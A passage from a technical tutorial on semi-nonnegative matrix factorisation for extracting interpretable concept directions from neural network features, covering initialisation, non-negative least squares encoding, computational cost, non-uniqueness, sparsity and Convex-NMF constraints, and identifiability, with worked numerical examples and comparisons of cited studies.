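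A simpler choice is to fill U with random numbers between 0 and 1. Gillis and Kumar also propose two starting points based on the SVD, which gives the lowest possible error for a given number of components but allows negative weights. One converts the SVD with k − 1 components into a semi-NMF with k concepts and the same error, which is always possible.

The other method takes all k SVD components and checks whether the rebuilt images lie strictly on one side of some plane through the origin. If they do, the components can be recombined into k directions with non-negative weights without changing the reconstruction. The result is a global optimum, because no factorisation with k components has a lower reconstruction error than the SVD. If the check fails, the algorithm shifts the weights by roughly the smallest constant that makes it succeed, and uses the result as a starting point for coordinate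 descent.

Gillis and Kumar compared the four starts on photographs of faces and on two signed datasets, Ionosphere and Wave. The table gives the percentage by which the error after 100 iterations of coordinate descent exceeds the error of the SVD with k components. The random and K-means figures are averages over ten runs.

| Start | Faces, k = 49 | Ionosphere, k = 3 | Ionosphere, k = 5 | Ionosphere, k = 10 | Wave, k = 10 |
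|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.59 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| K-means plus 0.2 | 6.00 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| SVD, k − 1 components | 1.18 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 1.57 | 0.25 |
| SVD, k components | 0 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |

The SVD start with k components reached a global optimum within ten iterations in three of these five cases. It was the worst choice for Ionosphere with three concepts, where further iterations did not improve the result. Gillis and Kumar recommend trying this start first, then random and K-means starts if its error is clearly higher than the SVD's. They see little practical use for the start with k − 1 components, which did worse than random starts in most of their experiments.

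On neural network features, the initialisation seems to affect speed more than quality. Shafran and colleagues needed an average of 1,484 iterations when starting from K-means, 2,474 from an SVD-based initialisation and 3,325 from random numbers, although these averages varied widely between layers. The directions from all three initialisations scored about equally well on detecting concepts in text and on steering the model.

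Two runs can have similar errors or scores but find different concepts. For ordinary NMF, *An Exterior Method for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Lu, Monsoor and colleagues, 2026) compared the factors from different algorithms in more than 400 settings and found distinct local minima in only four. However, it counts two solutions as equivalent if one is a rotation of the other, and rotating a set of concepts mixes them into different ones. An analyst who plans to name the concepts should run the algorithm from several starts and compare the columns of W directly.

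Lu (2025), in *A Globally Optimal Analytic Solution for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, claims to avoid the problem with a formula that always matches the SVD's error, even for signed data. This cannot be right in general. Suppose six images have three features each, and their feature vectors point in the positive and negative directions along each axis. The SVD rebuilds them exactly with three components, but non-negative combinations of three directions cannot cover all of three-dimensional space. A fast method that was optimal for every signed matrix would also contradict the hardness result, unless P = NP.

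Lu's experiments use only non-negative data, for which Gillis and Kumar had already shown that the SVD almost always leads to an optimum. In Lu's comparison on a dataset of 178 wines with seven concepts, an iterative semi-NMF solver had an error of 69.6, against 9.6 for ordinary NMF. Every NMF solution is also a valid semi-NMF solution, so the iterative solver was far from the optimum.

### Fixing the scale

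Scaling up a column of U and scaling down its direction to match leaves the product unchanged. Ding and colleagues show that if the factors start out rescaled in this way, they stay rescaled by the same amounts after each update and give the same reconstruction.

The analyst can fix the scale during or after the computation. If every direction has length 1, Uᵢⱼ is the length of concept j's contribution to image i. In the example both directions have length √2, so rescaling them to length 1 changes the stripes activations from (2, 0, 1) to (2.83, 0, 1.41). Shafran and colleagues instead give each concept's activations unit length and rescale the direction to compensate. Some convention is essential if the objective penalises large activations, because the algorithm could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking U and enlarging W, without changing any concept.

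### Encoding a new image

Once the dictionary is fixed, a new image with features a needs only a row of activations u:

minimise ‖a − Wu‖² subject to u ≥ 0.

This is non-negative least squares (NNLS). Every local minimum is a global minimum, and the solution is unique if no direction in W is a combination of the others. The U step during training consists of one such problem for each of the n images, although the algorithms above only improve the answers at each pass instead of solving the problems fully.

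Suppose a new image has features (1, −2), and the concept directions are (1, −1) for stripes and (1, 1) for grass. Without the sign constraint, the weights are 1.5 and −0.5, which reconstruct the features exactly: 1.5·(1, −1) − 0.5·(1, 1) = (1, −2). Non-negative least squares (NNLS) does not allow negative weights, so it returns 1.5 for stripes and 0 for grass. The reconstruction is then (1.5, −1.5), with a residual of (−0.5, −0.5) and a squared error of 0.5.

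This answer is the best one if the residual meets two conditions. It must be at right angles to every active direction, since otherwise changing that activation would reduce the error. Its dot product with every inactive direction must be zero or negative, since otherwise switching that concept on would reduce the error. Here the dot product is 0 with stripes, which is active, and −1 with grass, which is inactive, so both conditions hold.

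Setting the negative weight to zero gave the right answer here only because the directions are at right angles. With the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), the unconstrained weights for an image (1, −1) are 2 and −1. Replacing −1 with 0 gives the reconstruction (2, 0) and a squared error of 2. NNLS also lowers the first weight to 1, which halves the error.

Lawson and Hanson published the first widely used NNLS algorithm in 1974. It adds one concept at a time, refits the active ones and drops any whose weight would become negative. It reaches the exact solution in a finite number of steps. The Python library SciPy includes a version as `optimize.nnls`. Coordinate descent with W fixed also works. Parekh and colleagues encode new images this way, with an added sparsity penalty.

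### Cost, software and larger datasets

The products AᵀU and AW usually take the most computation, at npk multiplications each. The products involving UᵀU and WᵀW add terms of order nk² and pk². For the ten images with 1,960 rows and 512 features from earlier, 20 concepts require about 42 million multiplications per iteration, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. Ding and colleagues give a higher operation count for their U step, with terms in n² and p², but none of the products in their rule requires that many operations.

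With a very large dictionary, nk² becomes larger than npk. For 10,000 concepts and 768 features, it is 13 times as large. Memory can also run out, since a million images with a 14 by 14 grid and 768 features would fill about 600 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The algorithm does not need to hold all the data in memory at once, because AᵀU and UᵀU are sums over images that can be computed in batches, and each row of U depends only on its own image and W. But every iteration still requires a full pass through the data, and there may be hundreds or thousands of iterations.

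The PyPI page for *Overcomplete* describes it as a compact PyTorch research library for extracting concepts from large vision models. Its documentation, by the Kempner Institute at Harvard, covers a semi-NMF class with multiplicative updates, projected gradient descent with an optional sparsity penalty, and a function for encoding new data. The example in the documentation uses 10,000 concepts. Gillis and Kumar provide MATLAB code for their algorithms, and Shafran and colleagues have released the code for their language-model experiments.

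Recent work on faster solvers has concentrated on ordinary NMF. Lu and colleagues' method, eNMF, starts from the SVD, rotates the factors as close as possible to the non-negative region, and finishes with a form of coordinate descent. In the same running time, its reconstruction error was up to 30% lower than that of 81 combinations of existing algorithms and initialisations. A faster approximate SVD worked almost as well as the exact one, which helps with large matrices. eNMF needs non-negative data, so it cannot handle a residual stream, but Gillis and Kumar's SVD initialisation with k components similarly starts semi-NMF from the best unconstrained factorisation and then repairs the signs.

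For very large collections, many researchers train a sparse autoencoder instead. The Kempner Institute's *Archetypal SAEs*, a post about research on vision models, says these networks scale better than older factorisation methods because they can use the standard training tools and hardware of deep learning. Researchers who use semi-NMF have mostly kept their matrices small, for example by analysing one class or one word at a time. Shafran and colleagues fitted the dictionaries for their main concept-detection tests to 200 sentences.

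## What does requiring non-negative activations achieve by itself?

When activations cannot be negative, each concept in an image can only be absent, with an activation of zero, or present to some degree. Principal component analysis (PCA) allows negative activations, so an analyst has to guess whether an activation of −2 for grass means sand, an indoor scene or less grass than usual.

### Every reconstruction lies in a cone

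Every reconstructed image lies in the cone of the concept directions. With one direction, the cone is a ray from the origin. With two, it is a flat wedge with its tip at the origin and one direction along each side. With three that do not lie in one plane, it is a three-sided pyramid that widens without end from its tip at the origin, with one direction along each edge.

An image's position in the pyramid determines its activations. Only one concept is active on an edge, two on a side, and all three in the interior. Moving straight out from the tip multiplies all the activations by the same factor. If there are only three features and an image falls outside the pyramid, non-negative least squares replaces it with the nearest point on the surface, where at least one activation is zero. A narrow cone therefore tends to produce many zeros, while a cone wide enough to hold every image in its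 interior produces none.

*Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (Vu Thanh, 2024) describes ordinary NMF with the same picture. For an exact fit, NMF's cone must contain all the images and lie inside the region where no feature is negative. Semi-NMF drops the second requirement because W can have negative entries. Its cone must still contain the images, but it can be much wider than they require.

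### Opposites need two directions

With non-negative activations, a dictionary that has a direction for daylight cannot use the negative of that direction for darkness. PCA can represent both on one axis, with bright scenes at one end and dark scenes at the other, but semi-NMF needs a second direction.

Ding and colleagues factorise a small matrix of seven vectors, which K-means sorts into two groups, the first three and the last four. The first group has positive weights on the SVD's first component, and the second has negative weights. Semi-NMF instead gives each group its own direction, and every vector has its larger activation on its own group's direction. The two directions are nearly opposite, at 151 degrees apart.

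Two directions help when the two ends of an axis are not mirror images. For example, night scenes often contain street lamps and headlights, and reversing the sign of that pattern would not give anything typical of daytime. PCA has to fit both ends with one line, while semi-NMF can fit a separate direction to each.

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, regard the split as a defect. They study sparse autoencoders, which usually have non-negative activations too, and argue that the constraint breaks the single axis of male versus female into two directions. Their alternative keeps the activations with the largest absolute values, whatever their sign. Across four language models, it reconstructed the internal vectors better at most of the sparsity levels tested. One of its directions had positive activations for "man" and negative ones for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. *Sign-Aware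 Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises a similar objection, that splitting an axis doubles the number of directions it takes up.

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained both kinds of autoencoder on image patches from the vision model DINOv2, with 4,096 directions and 40 active per patch. Allowing negative activations raised the mean squared error from 0.217 to 0.235. However, it also made the dictionaries from separate training runs slightly more alike, with the average cosine similarity of matched directions rising from 0.836 to 0.862. Nelson and colleagues suggest that differences in training may explain why their errors rose while those of Zhu and colleagues fell.

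Zero is also the midpoint between two opposites on a signed axis, so setting an activation to zero does not clearly remove anything. Nelson and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why non-negative activations scored higher than signed ones (0.381 against 0.330) on a test that zeroes activations to remove misleading cues from a language model's internal vectors. Zhu and colleagues found that signed activations scored higher on this kind of test with a different model, so the evidence is inconclusive. Two separate directions still seem better than one signed axis for listing what an image contains, because an analyst can name each direction from the images that activate it most.

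Even then, an activation above zero does not guarantee that a concept is present. Suppose the direction for daylight is w and the direction for darkness is exactly −w. The activations (0, 3) and (5, 8) both give the reconstruction −3w. The first describes a dark scene and the second a scene with plenty of both daylight and darkness, but both have the same squared error.

### One extra direction makes any weights non-negative

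Gillis and Kumar prove that any factorisation with k directions and weights of either sign can be rewritten as a semi-NMF with k + 1 directions and exactly the same reconstruction. A PCA with 20 components therefore needs at most 21 directions as a semi-NMF, rather than 40, two for each axis.

The proof adds one direction to the original ones, equal to minus their sum:

wₖ₊₁ = −(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ).

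All k + 1 directions now sum to zero. The new direction starts with a weight of zero in every image. Adding the same number t to all k + 1 weights of an image changes its reconstruction by

t(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ + wₖ₊₁) = 0.

For each image, t is the size of the most negative weight, or zero if the image has no negative weights. This makes every weight non-negative without changing the reconstruction.

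For example, the vector (−1, 2) has weights −1 and 2 on the coordinate axes (1, 0) and (0, 1). The extra direction is (−1, −1), with a starting weight of 0. The most negative weight is −1, so t = 1 and the weights (−1, 2, 0) become (0, 3, 1). The reconstruction is

0·(1, 0) + 3·(0, 1) + 1·(−1, −1) = (−1, 2).

The three directions surround the origin, so every vector in the plane is a combination of them with non-negative weights. The constraint U ≥ 0 therefore no longer excludes any reconstruction.

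The theorem also limits how much the constraint can increase the error. The lowest error that semi-NMF can approach with k concepts is at least the SVD's error with k components and at most its error with k − 1. With 20 concepts, the constraint increases the error by no more than dropping the twentieth SVD component would.

The conversion does not make the weights easier to interpret, though. Suppose the first axis runs from night (negative) to day (positive), and the second from outdoors (negative) to indoors (positive). The extra direction (−1, −1) then stands for "night and outdoors". A night scene that is neither clearly indoors nor clearly outdoors has the signed weights (−1, 0), which become (0, 1, 1). This looks like one unit of "indoors" and one unit of "night and outdoors", but the "indoors" weight only cancels the "outdoors" part of the extra direction.

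Four separate directions for day, night, indoors and outdoors would be much clearer than three, but semi-NMF's objective does not favour them because three already fit perfectly. Nelson and colleagues note that the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders, by contrast, often contain near-opposite pairs. The limit on active concepts probably contributes to this, since the conversion above can leave almost all the weights positive, whereas a direct opposite needs only one active concept.

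### When the extra direction is unnecessary

Sometimes the original number of directions is enough. If the SVD needs k components to rebuild a matrix exactly, Gillis and Kumar show that semi-NMF can do the same with k directions only if all the non-zero images lie strictly on one side of some plane through the origin. This condition is also sufficient. The region on one side of such a plane is a half-space. In symbols, there must be a vector z such that

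aᵢ · z > 0 for every non-zero image aᵢ.

The condition is necessary. An exact fit with k directions requires them to be linearly independent, so some vector z has a dot product of 1 with each of them. For this z, aᵢ · z equals the sum of image i's activations, which is positive unless aᵢ is zero.

Gillis and Kumar prove the other half by starting from signed weights. The values aᵢ · z form a column of positive numbers, one per image. They add to each column of weights the smallest multiple of this positive column that removes the negative entries, and change the directions to compensate. As a result, each concept usually has zero activation in one image and is active in all the others. Such a solution is optimal but gives almost no information about which concepts are absent from an image.

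The three images in the running example, (2, −2), (3, 3) and (2, 0), meet the condition with z = (1, 0) because they all have a positive first feature. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) do not meet it because they surround the origin. They need three directions, although they have only two features.

The condition becomes harder to meet as the number of images grows. For 20 vectors pointing in random directions in a plane, the chance that they all fit in one half-plane is about 1 in 26,000, but real features are rarely spread this evenly. Non-negative features always meet the condition with z as a vector of ones, because the features of every non-zero image have a positive sum. Signed features can also meet it if all the images share a large component. The condition holds if every image has a positive dot product with the average image, which is quick to check. Otherwise, another z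 may still work, and a linear program can determine whether one exists.

Mean-centred features cannot meet the condition. They sum to zero over all images, so the values aᵢ · z also sum to zero for any z and cannot all be positive. Centring the running example turns the three images into (−0.33, −2.33), (0.67, 2.67) and (−0.33, −0.33), which increases the angle between images 1 and 2 from 90 to 174 degrees. Two directions with non-negative activations can no longer rebuild all three images exactly. No best pair exists either, because the squared error approaches its lower limit of about 0.034 as the directions become almost opposite, but never reaches it.

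Centring can therefore create opposites that the original features did not have. An image without grass becomes one with less grass than average, which may need its own direction. This may also explain some of the opposite pairs in sparse autoencoders, since the ones Nelson and colleagues trained subtract a learned offset that starts near the centre of the data. It seems better not to centre the features without a specific reason.

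When k is too small for an exact fit, as it usually is in practice, the condition for matching the SVD's error applies to the images rebuilt from k SVD components. Gillis and Kumar's SVD start therefore checks those images. On Wave, Gillis and Kumar found that the condition held for all three values of k they tried (3, 5 and 10). If the condition holds for one value of k, it also holds for every larger value.

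For non-negative features, the condition holds at every k as long as any two images are linked by a chain of images in which each shares a non-zero feature with the next. The SVD's first component then has a positive weight in every image. Most non-negative matrices in practice are connected in this way.

The shape of the matrix also affects how easily the condition is met. Gillis and Kumar simulated very noisy matrices and looked for 20 concepts. Their SVD-based method came within 0.01% of the SVD's error for 86% of the matrices with 100 images and 200 features, but for only 0.4% of those with 200 images and 100 features. A matrix of image patches usually has more patches than features, so the condition is harder to meet.

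When semi-NMF reaches the SVD's error, its directions only recombine the SVD's components. Gillis and Kumar therefore question whether applying semi-NMF to non-negative data makes sense. In this case, it compresses the data no better than the SVD. It could still be useful for interpretation, but only if the recombination it finds is more meaningful than the many others with the same error.

### Different concepts with the same fit

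The running example has many such recombinations. All three dictionaries in this table rebuild the three images exactly, and none uses a negative activation.

| Concept directions | Image 1 (2, −2) | Image 2 (3, 3) | Image 3 (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) and (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 3) | (1, 1) |
| (1, −2) and (0, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, 9) | (2, 4) |
| (1, −10) and (1, 10) | (1.1, 0.9) | (1.35, 1.65) | (1, 1) |

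The first dictionary is the original one, with stripes and grass. The second fits the same images with the same error, but every image now contains both concepts. Image 2, which had no stripes under the first dictionary, has the highest activation for both concepts under the second, so an analyst who named each concept from its top image would use the same image for both.

The second factorisation comes from multiplying the activations by an invertible matrix T and multiplying the dictionary by a matrix that reverses the effect:

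U′ = UT and W′ = W(T⁻¹)ᵀ, so U′W′ᵀ = UTT⁻¹Wᵀ = UWᵀ.

Here T = [[1, 1], [1, 3]]. If T has no negative entries, U′ has none either. The inverse of T usually has negative entries, but W′ is allowed to contain them. In ordinary NMF, W′ would also have to be non-negative, which rules out many choices of T. Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos (2017), in *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, show that when k is no larger than the number of directions the SVD needs for an exact fit, all exact factorisations with k directions are related by such a matrix.

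In geometric terms, T replaces the dictionary's cone with another that still contains all the images. The first dictionary's cone is a 90-degree wedge with images 1 and 2 on its sides, and the second's is a 153-degree wedge. Any wedge narrower than 180 degrees that contains the first one also gives an exact fit. Non-negativity excludes some dictionaries, because neither direction can lie strictly between images 1 and 2, but it does not determine how far outside them the directions lie.

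Vu Thanh gives a recipe for widening the cone of any dictionary with two or more different directions. It moves each direction away from their average w̄:

wⱼ′ = (1 + α)wⱼ − αw̄, for any α > 0.

To compensate, each activation moves towards the average activation for that image. The third dictionary in the table comes from the first with α = 9. The stripes-only image now has activations of 1.1 and 0.9, which looks like a nearly even mixture. A larger α would make them more alike. The recipe leaves the product UWᵀ unchanged, so it also works when the fit is only approximate. Semi-NMF with two or more concepts therefore never has a unique solution, even if we ignore the order and scale of the concepts.

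Ding and colleagues' run of the algorithm on a small example shows this freedom. None of the activations is zero, so all seven reconstructed vectors lie strictly inside the cone. Tilting either direction slightly within the plane of the two directions would therefore give the same error with different activations. The averages of the two groups are about 109 degrees apart, compared with 151 degrees for the concept directions, so treating the directions as typical members of each group would exaggerate the difference between the groups.

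Limiting the number of active concepts does not remove the problem in practice. Nelson and colleagues trained standard sparse autoencoders on DINOv2 twice with the same settings, and the concepts the two runs activated for the same patch had an overlap of only 0.519 on a scale from 0 to 1. A version with signed activations and a more powerful encoder reduced the error from 0.217 to 0.191, but the overlap fell to 0.356. Low error and non-negative activations are therefore not enough to identify meaningful concepts. Choosing between dictionaries that fit equally well requires a further constraint or evidence from outside the factorisation.

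## Which further constraints make the factors easier to interpret?

Semi-NMF only requires the activations to be non-negative, so infinitely many dictionaries fit equally well, because the directions can always spread further apart. Researchers narrow the choice by adding constraints on the activations or the directions. Most of these constraints make one factor easier to interpret but increase the reconstruction error.

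### A price on activations

Parekh and colleagues expect each image to contain only a few of their 20 concepts, so they add a cost for every activation:

minimise ‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ‖U‖₁, subject to U ≥ 0 and ‖wⱼ‖ ≤ 1 for every direction.

The L1 norm ‖U‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in U, which equals the sum of all activations because they are non-negative. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty on this sum.

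The penalty would be useless without the bound on length. In the running example, the activations (2, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) add up to 7. Multiplying both directions by 1,000 and dividing the activations by 1,000 gives the same reconstruction and cuts the sum to 0.007 without making any more of the activations zero. Longer directions would always allow a lower penalty, so no best solution would exist. With the bound, every direction in use ends up with a length of exactly 1, because stretching a shorter one and shrinking its activations to match would lower the penalty without changing the fit.

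For directions of length 1, the update for one concept's activations becomes

uⱼ ← max(0, Rwⱼ − λ/2),

where R is what remains of A after subtracting the other concepts. The penalty lowers each activation by λ/2 and sets it to zero if it would otherwise have been smaller than that. With the directions of the example rescaled to length 1 and held fixed, λ = 1 lowers the stripes activations from (2.83, 0, 1.41) to (2.33, 0, 0.91). Strong activations shrink along with weak ones, so the penalty makes every concept look weaker than it is. At λ = 3, image 3 loses both stripes and grass, while images 1 and 2 keep their single concepts. Images that spread their features over several concepts are the first to go blank.

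Parekh and colleagues use λ = 1 throughout. That value may not suit another layer, because λ must double to have the same effect when all the features double.

The penalty also helps to choose between dictionaries. The three in the previous section all rebuild the example exactly, but once their directions are scaled to length 1, their activations add up to very different totals.

| Concept directions before rescaling | Sum of activations |
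|---|---|
| (1, −1) and (1, 1) | 9.9 |
| (1, −2) and (0, 1) | 30.7 |
| (1, −10) and (1, 10) | 70.3 |

By the triangle inequality, an image's activations add up to at least the length of its feature vector, and they equal that length only if all its active directions point the same way as the vector. Directions far outside the data therefore require larger total activations, and the original stripes and grass directions give the smallest total of any exact fit with two directions.

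If a third direction is allowed, adding (1, 0), which points straight at image 3, lowers the total from 9.9 to 9.1. The zebra in a field then has one concept of its own instead of a mix of stripes and grass. Its activations are sparser, but they no longer show what the image has in common with the other two. An L1 penalty with a large k can favour this kind of merging whenever two concepts often occur together.

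### One concept per image

The strictest form of sparsity allows each image a single concept with an activation of exactly 1, which gives K-means clustering. If c(i) is the cluster of image i, row i of UWᵀ is simply the direction for that cluster. The K-means objective is therefore already a matrix factorisation:

Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − w_c(i)‖² = ‖A − UWᵀ‖².

In this case, UᵀU is a diagonal matrix of cluster sizes and AᵀU holds the sum of the features in each cluster. The dictionary step W = AᵀU(UᵀU)⁻¹ then returns the cluster averages, or centroids.

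Ding and colleagues derive semi-NMF by loosening this constraint. If the 1 can be any non-negative number, images in the same cluster can differ in how strongly they show its concept. If several entries in a row can be positive, an image can also belong to several clusters to different degrees. Every K-means solution satisfies the conditions of semi-NMF, so the best semi-NMF never has a larger error than K-means with the same k.

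Ding and colleagues show that semi-NMF becomes a form of clustering if the columns of U must be orthogonal. Because U has no negative entries, two columns can be orthogonal only if no image activates both. Each image therefore has at most one concept, although the strength of that concept can still vary.

With two clusters, K-means groups image 3 of the example, the zebra in a field, with image 1. The centroids are (2, −1) and (3, 3), and the squared error is 2, compared with zero for semi-NMF. The clustering describes the zebra image only as stripes and omits the grass. Hard clustering suits a collection that divides into types, such as day and night scenes, but it is a poor model of photographs that contain several things.

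### Directions built from real images

Convex-NMF leaves U as it is and restricts the dictionary. Every direction must be a weighted average of the images' feature vectors:

W = AᵀC, with C ≥ 0 and each column of C adding up to 1.

The n × k matrix C shows which images make up each concept and how much each one contributes. An analyst can look at these images as well as those with the highest activations.

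The constraint also stops the cone from widening. The directions must lie within the cone of the images, and an exact fit requires the images to lie within the cone of the directions. In the running example the two cones must therefore coincide, so the directions can only be those of images 1 and 2, stripes and grass, and Convex-NMF rules out the other two dictionaries in the table.

With real data, a few averages cannot usually enclose all the images, and the error rises. Ding and colleagues' matrix of seven vectors gives a small example. The residual with two components was 0.30877 for Convex-NMF, about 10% more than the 0.27944 for semi-NMF, which had almost matched the SVD. (These must be fractions of the matrix's own norm, which is about 34.)

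In return, the Convex-NMF directions became typical members of their groups. After scaling all columns to length 1, Ding and colleagues measured a distance from the K-means centroids of 0.53 for the semi-NMF dictionary and 0.08 for the Convex-NMF dictionary. The two semi-NMF directions were about 19 and 24 degrees from their centroids, and the two Convex-NMF directions were each about 3 degrees away. On four random two-dimensional datasets with three clusters each, the Convex-NMF directions almost always lay inside the clusters, while the semi-NMF directions tended to lie well away from them.

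Convex-NMF also produced four zeros among the 14 activations in U for the seven vectors, while semi-NMF produced none. The geometry explains this well, because a cone built from averages is narrow and leaves many images outside it.

Ding and colleagues offer two other explanations, and both have gaps. The first is a proof for the special case in which the images' feature vectors have equal length and are at right angles to one another. They conclude that the best solution takes k single images as the concepts and gives all other images zero activations. But with two such images and one concept, averaging the two gives the same error as choosing one. The proof shows only that no image has more than one active concept, and the feature vectors of images from a single class are rarely at right angles. The second explanation is that Convex-NMF usually has more parameters than semi-NMF, even though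 it is a special case of semi-NMF, so some of the parameters must be zero. But the extra parameters could equally be redundant, since many different weightings of the images produce the same average.

Their experiments support the claim better than the theory does. They ran both methods ten times on each of seven datasets and counted an activation as zero if it was below a thousandth of its column's average. They measured accuracy by comparing the resulting clusters with known classes.

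| Dataset | Non-zero activations, semi-NMF | Non-zero activations, Convex-NMF | Accuracy, K-means | Accuracy, semi-NMF | Accuracy, Convex-NMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 97.2% | 61.5% | 0.445 | 0.487 | 0.479 |
| URCS | 96.9% | 64.5% | 0.425 | 0.563 | 0.534 |
| WebKB4 | 99.9% | 59.8% | 0.389 | 0.438 | 0.436 |
| Log | 91.0% | 50.7% | 0.688 | 0.739 | 0.726 |
| WebAce | 95.4% | 64.3% | 0.400 | 0.416 | 0.409 |
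| Ionosphere | 81.8% | 49.9% | 0.422 | 0.595 | 0.547 |
| Wave | 97.5% | 48.6% | 0.502 | 0.590 | 0.574 |

Between 82 and 99.9% of semi-NMF's activations were non-zero, so the constraint U ≥ 0 produced little sparsity by itself. Convex-NMF reduced this to between 49 and 64%, with slightly lower accuracy on every dataset. Its columns of U also overlapped less, averaging 0.11 to 0.51 compared with 0.55 to 0.91 for semi-NMF, on a scale where 0 means that no image activates both of two concepts.

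Four of the seven datasets are collections of documents, one consists of computer log messages, and Ionosphere and Wave are small signed benchmarks, so none of this is neural network data. The Ionosphere accuracies also look unreliable. The dataset has two classes, and Ding and colleagues match clusters to classes as favourably as possible, so no method should score below 0.5, yet K-means has 0.422. They also report 0.729 for semi-NMF on the same data in the text but 0.595 in the table. The gap in sparsity is more trustworthy than the small differences in accuracy because it is large and appears on all seven datasets.

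The computation Convex-NMF requires grows quickly with the number of images. Its update rules use the positive and negative parts of AAᵀ, which has one entry for every pair of images. For 100,000 patches, that is 10 billion entries, or 40 gigabytes at four bytes each.

A more basic limitation is that averaging images can't subtract a concept from them. Suppose no image shows stripes alone, and image 1 is (3, −1), which is two units of stripes and one of grass. Convex-NMF would return (3, −1) as its purest "stripes" direction, with the grass still in it. The L1 penalty has the same weakness, since it also draws the directions towards the data. Archetypal SAE restricts the directions of a sparse autoencoder to averages of the data, so it has this limitation too.

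### Directions that use few features

The columns of W, which are the concept directions, can also be made sparse. After each update of W, Shafran and colleagues keep the largest 1% of each column's entries by absolute value and set the rest to zero. For GPT-2 they keep 5%, because its layers are smaller. This leaves about 140 neurons per concept in Llama 3.1 and about 150 in GPT-2, few enough to list.

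Such lists let researchers compare concepts by the neurons they share. In GPT-2 Small, the directions for the seven days of the week shared a core set of neurons, and each day also had some of its own. Saturday and Sunday shared more neurons with each other than with the working days. The days shared few neurons with randomly chosen concepts.

Shafran and colleagues tested three levels of sparsity by pushing the model along each direction and rating the text it produced, from 0 to 2, for a combination of fluency and closeness to the concept. Over five layers of Llama 3.1, the average scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.45 when they kept 1% of entries, from 0.07 to 0.41 with 5%, and from 0.05 to 0.34 with 10%. The 1% setting scored highest in every layer. These differences are modest compared with the variation between individual concepts, which had a standard deviation of around 0.3 in most layers.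 All three settings are sparse, so the test doesn't show how directions that use every feature would score.

Setting entries to zero can raise the squared error, so the usual guarantee that the error falls no longer holds. The constraint also doesn't suit every layer, because rotating the axes can turn a sparse direction into one that uses every feature. Shafran and colleagues apply it to neurons with a non-linear function, where the axes are special, but the case for it is much weaker in a residual stream or a CLIP embedding.

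### When is there only one answer?

A constraint may make the factors easier to interpret without making them correct. Fu and colleagues call a factorisation identifiable if every solution equals the true pair of factors, apart from the order and scale of the concepts. The known conditions for identifiability mainly cover ordinary NMF.

One constraint that helps is **separability**, which requires at least one image per concept to contain only that concept. A weaker condition requires the activations to be **sufficiently scattered**. With three concepts, an analyst can rescale each image's activations to add up to 1 and plot the images inside a triangle whose corners represent images of a single concept. Separability requires an image at every corner, whereas sufficient scattering, which *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) explains in terms of cones, only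 requires the images to span a region containing the circle that touches all three sides (along with a technical condition for borderline cases). For example, images that mix each pair of concepts four to one, in both directions, would be enough.

Ordinary NMF has a unique exact solution if both U and W are sufficiently scattered and k equals the rank of the data matrix. For W, scattering means roughly that each concept has some features almost to itself. According to *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022), the activations are typically scattered enough because they are sparse, but the dictionary often is not. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* gives a condition that is both necessary and sufficient only for two concepts.

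For semi-NMF, the condition on W does not rule out rival dictionaries, because they may contain negative entries too. In the running example, after the 45-degree rotation that removed the negative numbers, images 1 and 2 lie exactly on the two axes. NMF's cone must contain both images and cannot extend beyond the axes, so stripes and grass are NMF's only exact solution with two concepts. Semi-NMF on the same rotated matrix can still tilt both directions outwards.

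Something else has to stop the cone from widening. If every concept has a pure image and the directions are linearly independent, the pure images mark the edges of the true cone. The restriction to averages then recovers the true directions exactly, even if they have negative entries. The L1 penalty with unit-length directions also recovers them if only exact fits with k concepts are compared, because any wider cone gives a larger penalty. Fu and colleagues mention several older methods from remote sensing and machine learning that also rely on pure images and assume nothing about zeros in the dictionary.

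*Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) addresses the signed case more directly. It rewrites the non-negative affine autoencoder, a version of semi-NMF that neuroscientists have used for neural recordings, as a convex problem. It claims to give the first necessary and sufficient identifiability conditions for such a model. The result depends on the autoencoder's objective, so it does not make plain semi-NMF identifiable.

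Zeros in U matter under any of these approaches. If concept j is active in every image, part of it can move into the direction of another concept l:

uⱼwⱼᵀ + uₗwₗᵀ = (uⱼ − εuₗ)wⱼᵀ + uₗ(wₗ + εwⱼ)ᵀ.

For a small enough ε, all activations stay non-negative and the reconstruction is the same. If every photograph shows daylight, the fit doesn't determine how much of the daylight belongs to the direction for grass. *Blind nonnegative source separation using biological neural networks* (2017) cites a similar necessary condition for a related factorisation, that every source must be zero at least once. A zero in each column is not sufficient. Gillis and Kumar's SVD construction usually has one in each column, but its concepts are still active in nearly every image.

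*Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause* (Khalafyan, Allahverdyan and Hovhannisyan, 2025) describes this problem in the Swimmer dataset. The dataset has 256 stick figures with the same torso and four limbs, with each limb in one of four positions. Seventeen parts, one for the torso and one for each of the 16 limb positions, rebuild it exactly. With 16 or 17 concepts, NMF found the limbs but divided the torso among them, and the division changed with the random initialisation.

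These conditions are hard to verify. Exact tests of uniqueness are usually NP-complete, and Khalafyan and colleagues point out that the known classes of uniquely factorisable matrices are not stable under small perturbations, which real features always contain. An analyst can at least check for near-pure images by looking for rows of U with a single large entry. Small crops are more likely to be near-pure than whole photographs. In deep layers, however, a patch's features also carry information about its surroundings, so a crop that shows only grass is a better candidate than a grid position that falls on grass.

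### How many concepts?

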